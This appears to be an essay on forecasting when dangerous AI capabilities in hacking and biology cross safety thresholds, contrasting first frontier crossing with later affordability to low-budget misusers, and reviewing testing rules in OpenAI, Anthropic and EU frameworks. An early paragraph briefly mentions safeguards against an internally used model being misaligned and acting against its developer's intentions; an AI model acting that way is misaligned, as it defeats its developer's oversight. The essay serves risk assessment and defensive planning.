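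Some dangers arise before a model is on sale. The same framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before widely using a model with "high" hacking ability inside the company, in case the model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. For critical models, it requires safeguards during development. The price to customers is irrelevant to these risks, and it matters little to a government that wants to use the model for espionage or war.

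For the worst harms, one well-funded user may be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It describes the user as a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. That team could afford $2,000 a task, since 50 tasks would cost $100,000. Defenders therefore can't use a forecast of when the price will fall to $100 to predict when the team will become dangerous.

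Peak capability is hard to measure. METR points out that if a model's score keeps rising with spending, the score at which it levels off is undefined. In practice, peak capability is the best score anyone has paid for, so the date a model crosses a threshold depends on how much someone was willing to spend. Suppose a developer spends $20,000 a task to cross a threshold instead of waiting until the same result costs $2,000. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the first crossing comes about 11 months earlier, but a user with $100 gains the ability no sooner.

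### The case for a fixed cost

Many capability thresholds describe the people a model would help. OpenAI's high threshold for biology concerns "novice" users with a basic technical background, and Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is similar. The second cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, concerns small organisations. These definitions specify skill or size but not money. If a model can guide a novice through a task for $2,000, and the whole plan takes 50 such tasks, only novices with $100,000 could use it to complete the plan. Thresholds would fit the people they describe better if they also specified a budget.

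Both companies already take cost into account elsewhere. OpenAI requires, among other conditions, that a danger be "net new" before it tracks it, meaning that without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the same harm at the same scale and cost. A known attack can therefore count as a new danger if AI makes it much cheaper. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, an AI that does the same work could cost up to about $2.5 million a year. That threshold concerns Anthropic's own use of AI, but it shows that a company can include a cost limit in a threshold.

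Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Someone can track how close developers are to human-level AI by watching the few largest systems, but anyone worried that a novice will attack the power grid has to track that ability as it spreads to ever cheaper systems. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Governments could at first track the few places with enough uranium, but eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

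A forecast at a fixed cost has the opposite weakness to a peak forecast, because the date it gives is too late for users who can spend more. In the $2,000 example, users with more money have the ability 14 months before a user with $100 can afford it.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have anything similar. To prepare for biological threats, defenders could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many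 viruses. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these examples to illustrate the scale of effort needed.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related argument a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They expected it to become harder to control which systems exist and who gets them as the number of developers grew. They also noted that such controls block beneficial uses, and urged governments to reduce the harm done by a given capability once it has spread.

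Planning for a buffer requires both forecasts, because the first crossing marks its start and the access lag determines its length. Toner suggests that developers could lengthen it by delaying wide access, for example by keeping a new frontier model private for some months, and that forecasters could lengthen it by identifying a coming danger sooner. In the $2,000 example, defenders who learn of the ability at the first crossing have 14 months before a user with $100 can afford it. A convincing forecast six months before the crossing would give them 20 months. If evaluators overlooked the crossing for six months, defenders would have eight months.

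The 14-month buffer is an average based on price trends, and a real buffer could be much shorter. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models far better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Defenders might also face several new threats at once.

The start of a buffer can be just as uncertain. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. Hong and colleagues' trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI for novices in the laboratory, but it was too small to prove Toner wrong. Defenders may have to start work before anyone can show that AI has crossed the threshold.

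Some people have argued to Toner that the frontier is what matters for misuse too, because defenders with the newest model can stop attackers who use an older one. She thinks this will work in some cases. But somebody still has to install the defences, and she warns that infrastructure operators may find it extremely hard to change their security practices.

How much each date matters depends on how harm is spread across budgets. At a price c, the expected harm per year is

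harm(c) = Σ pᵢ · hᵢ, summed over every misuser i who can afford c

where pᵢ is the chance that misuser i succeeds in a given year and hᵢ is the damage that would follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five well-funded groups each have a 1% chance per year of causing 1,000 units of damage, and 10,000 poorer misusers each have a 1% chance of causing one unit. The first crossing then brings 50 units of expected harm a year, and the later fall in price adds another 100. A forecaster who tracks only peak capability misses the larger part. One who tracks only the $100 price misses about 58 units of expected harm in the 14 months before it. If each well-funded group could cause 100,000 units of damage, as might be true of a biological weapon, the first date would matter far more than the second.

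### Cheap tests and the near future

Whichever date forecasters use, they depend on tests. In his May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argues that thorough tests of reasoning models are becoming more expensive, perhaps costing millions of dollars a year, while the price of any ability already reached falls quickly. If evaluators save money on tests today, they may miss an ability that many people will soon be able to afford.

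In the $2,000 example, an evaluator who allows $100 a task would report on the first day that AI had not crossed the threshold. An evaluator who allows $2,000 would report that it had, and would have seen 14 months earlier what a $100 budget was going to buy. More generally, if prices fall r-fold a year, a test at m times the misuser's budget looks ahead by about

ln(m) / ln(r) years

If the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, evaluators would have to spend 13 times a misuser's budget on each task to see what that budget will buy in one year, and 169 times to see two years ahead. The results would probably still understate what misusers will be able to do, because McFadyen and colleagues found that new models also solve tasks that older ones couldn't solve within the limits tested.

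Task length mostly determines whether tests cost millions. Running 70 short cyber tasks ten times each would cost about $7,000 per model at AISI's average of $10 a run. The same 700 runs would cost $840,000 at $1,200 each, the price of a billion-token run like the longest in MirrorCode.

Evaluators can't easily make such tests smaller. daily.dev's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that evaluators can shrink ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks 100- to 200-fold without changing the ranking of models, but agent benchmarks only 2- to 3.5-fold. Repeating runs often enough for reliable statistics can multiply the cost by eight or more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 a run, far too little to show what a model can do with $2,000.

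A developer deciding whether to release one model may not need to look so far ahead. Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, and the next cheap model will get its own tests. Cottier's argument applies more strongly to governments and other defenders, who need to know what the whole market will offer next year. It also applies to releasing open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them when better software or cheaper hosting makes them more useful to misusers.

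### What current rules say about test spending

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to tying tests to misusers' resources. It covers the most capable models sold in the European Union. Developers sign it voluntarily, but regulators will assume that those who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

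Under the Code, developers must get at least as much out of a model in testing as the misusers in the developers' risk scenarios could. They must also use the best available methods to avoid underestimating the model, such as adjusting how much computing it may use to answer, and give test teams enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs. The misusers' resources are therefore a minimum for the test, and the other duties push spending higher. The test requirements don't specify an amount, and since developers write the scenarios, they largely decide how much money the misuser has.

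The Code's security rules require developers to protect their models from theft by groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An evaluator could use €1 million as the budget of a well-funded criminal group, but the Code doesn't require this.

Signatories must also estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The estimate covers each developer's own first crossing and need not include when the same ability will become cheap or when a competitor will offer it. Another clause ends the duty to protect a model from theft once anyone can download a more capable one (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). The comparison ignores what the two models cost to run, so a cheap model could lose its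 protection because of a downloadable one that few people can afford to use.

Any limit the Code set in tokens or compute would soon be out of date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, and if prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall 169-fold in two years. A limit based on misusers' budgets in euros would last longer.

Anthropic's rules on testing resources have become less specific. Its original 2023 policy set aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities in tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of attackers, because specific methods can become outdated. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", including tests without the model's safety training. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic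 commits only to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and says it can't yet describe in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods may later reveal more capability. AI Lab Watch reports in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company combines cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more rigorous ones. OpenAI's governance framework also allows for resource-intensive tests by outside experts, but the part on whether a risk is acceptable doesn't specify how much to spend. Treating a score as a lower bound is safer than treating it as final, but it doesn't show how much more capability a misuser with more money could get from the model.

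Developers have gone somewhat beyond fixed test conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code's testing rule. It notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts at some biology tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring cost savings in each phase of an attack. This would tell evaluators more about misusers' budgets than a success rate does, but the proposal doesn't commit the company to any level of spending.

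### A model forecasting question

A forecast about a threshold needs terms precise enough for two people with the same evidence to agree on the answer. For an invented test of 40 unpublished tasks, each a simulated attack on a company network, a question could read:

"By 31 December 2027, will an independent evaluator have shown that an AI model that anyone can download or pay to use can complete at least 50% of the tasks, with one attempt at each, at an average cost of $100 or less per task?"

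The average should include failed attempts and use ordinary list prices. The peak version changes the terms on cost and access:

| Term | Peak version | Fixed-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 40 simulated network attacks | Same |
| Score | 50%, one attempt per task | Same |
| Cost per task | No limit | $100 or less on average |
| Who must have access | The developer is enough | Any paying customer, or anyone by download |
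| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | Same |

Suppose that a model first reaches 50% on 1 March 2027, at $2,000 a task, and that the price of the same result then falls 13-fold a year. The answer to the peak version is yes from that day. At the deadline ten months later, a task still costs about $235, which is above the $100 limit, so the answer to the fixed-cost version is no. If the deadline were a year later, both answers would be yes, because the price would reach $100 around the end of April 2028.

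The question's wording matters even when the forecast is good. A question that limited the cost per success to $100, instead of the cost per attempt, would resolve about three months later. The peak-capability and fixed-cost questions differ in access as well as price. To find out how much of the delay between them is due to price, a forecaster would need a third version with no cost limit but the same access rule as the fixed-cost question. Someone also has to test the cheap models, because any small model at any setting could be the first to meet the $100 limit. If nobody tests that model, the question wrongly resolves to no.

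Before the first crossing, a forecaster can combine uncertainty about when it will happen with uncertainty about the lag. The chance that the ability is affordable by a date d is

P(affordable by d) = Σ P(first crossing at t) · P(lag ≤ d − t)

summed over the possible crossing dates t. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a first crossing in mid-2027, 30% to one in mid-2028 and 20% to one after 2029. For the lag to $100, the forecaster gives 30% to eight months, 40% to 14 months and 30% to 22 months, which correspond roughly to price falls of 75-fold, 13-fold and 5-fold a year. The forecasts are then:

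| By the end of | First crossing at any price | Affordable at $100 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 80% | 35% |
| 2029 | 80% | 71% |

A reader who saw only the first column would expect misusers with little money to have the ability much earlier than they will, and one who saw only the second might start preparing too late. The calculation treats the lag as independent of the crossing date. But if a developer crosses the threshold early by spending ten times as much, the lag gets longer, so forecasters should also predict what the first crossing will cost.

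### Problems with the fixed-cost measure

Few dangerous-capability tests come with cost records, and evaluators often publish only a single score. They could fix this cheaply by recording how much a run had cost when the model completed each task. One expensive run would then give scores for every smaller budget. METR warns that these scores aren't quite equivalent to scores from separate runs, because an agent that expects to stop after $100 may plan differently from one that expects $2,000. Evaluators could check for this difference by telling the agent its real limit in a few runs. They could also publish costs for biology tests without publishing the questions.

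Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, because incident reports rarely show what misusers paid. Forecasters can use several budgets, such as $10, $100, $1,000 and no limit. These would cover most misusers without losing much detail, since a tenfold difference in budget shifts the forecast date by less than a year at the 13-fold annual rate. Governments could choose among them based on the threat they are preparing for.

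A limit per task can also give a different answer from a limit on total spending. A misuser with $1,000 could afford a plan of ten tasks in which eight cost $20 each and two cost $300 each, since the total is $760, but a test that stops every task at $100 would record two failures. METR distinguishes a fixed allowance for every task from an average budget that an agent can divide according to difficulty. For a plan with many steps, a forecast question should specify the total budget and the number of tasks, and the agent should be free to divide the money. The model question above does this in part by limiting the average.

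Prices can be temporary or subsidised. An 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 Luna, brings the $100 date forward by seven or eight months at the 13-fold annual rate, and the company could reverse the cut. Forecasters could count only prices that last at least 90 days. That rule would suit forecasts about long operations, but someone who needs only a weekend of computing can use a short promotion, so forecasters should also record the first date at any public price. They can check whether a low price is likely to last by looking at what competing hosts charge for an open-weight model.

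A harder problem is that cheap models may never learn some skills, as Epoch AI warned in its reply to Ord. This weakens any forecast that only subtracts the lag from price trends. The fixed-cost question is still sound, because its answer stays no as long as no affordable model passes the test. Forecasters can assign some probability to the lag lasting past the deadline. A small model is also less likely to pass because of training on similar questions if the test consists of long, unpublished tasks.

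Inference may be only a small part of what an attack costs, so a forecasting question can set one budget for the whole task, including equipment and the wages of anyone who has to check the results. A simpler question about inference cost alone is good enough for automated searches through many weak targets, but it is of very little use to defenders for laboratory work. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with each new generation of cheap models would give better warning than forecasting when their price will reach $100.
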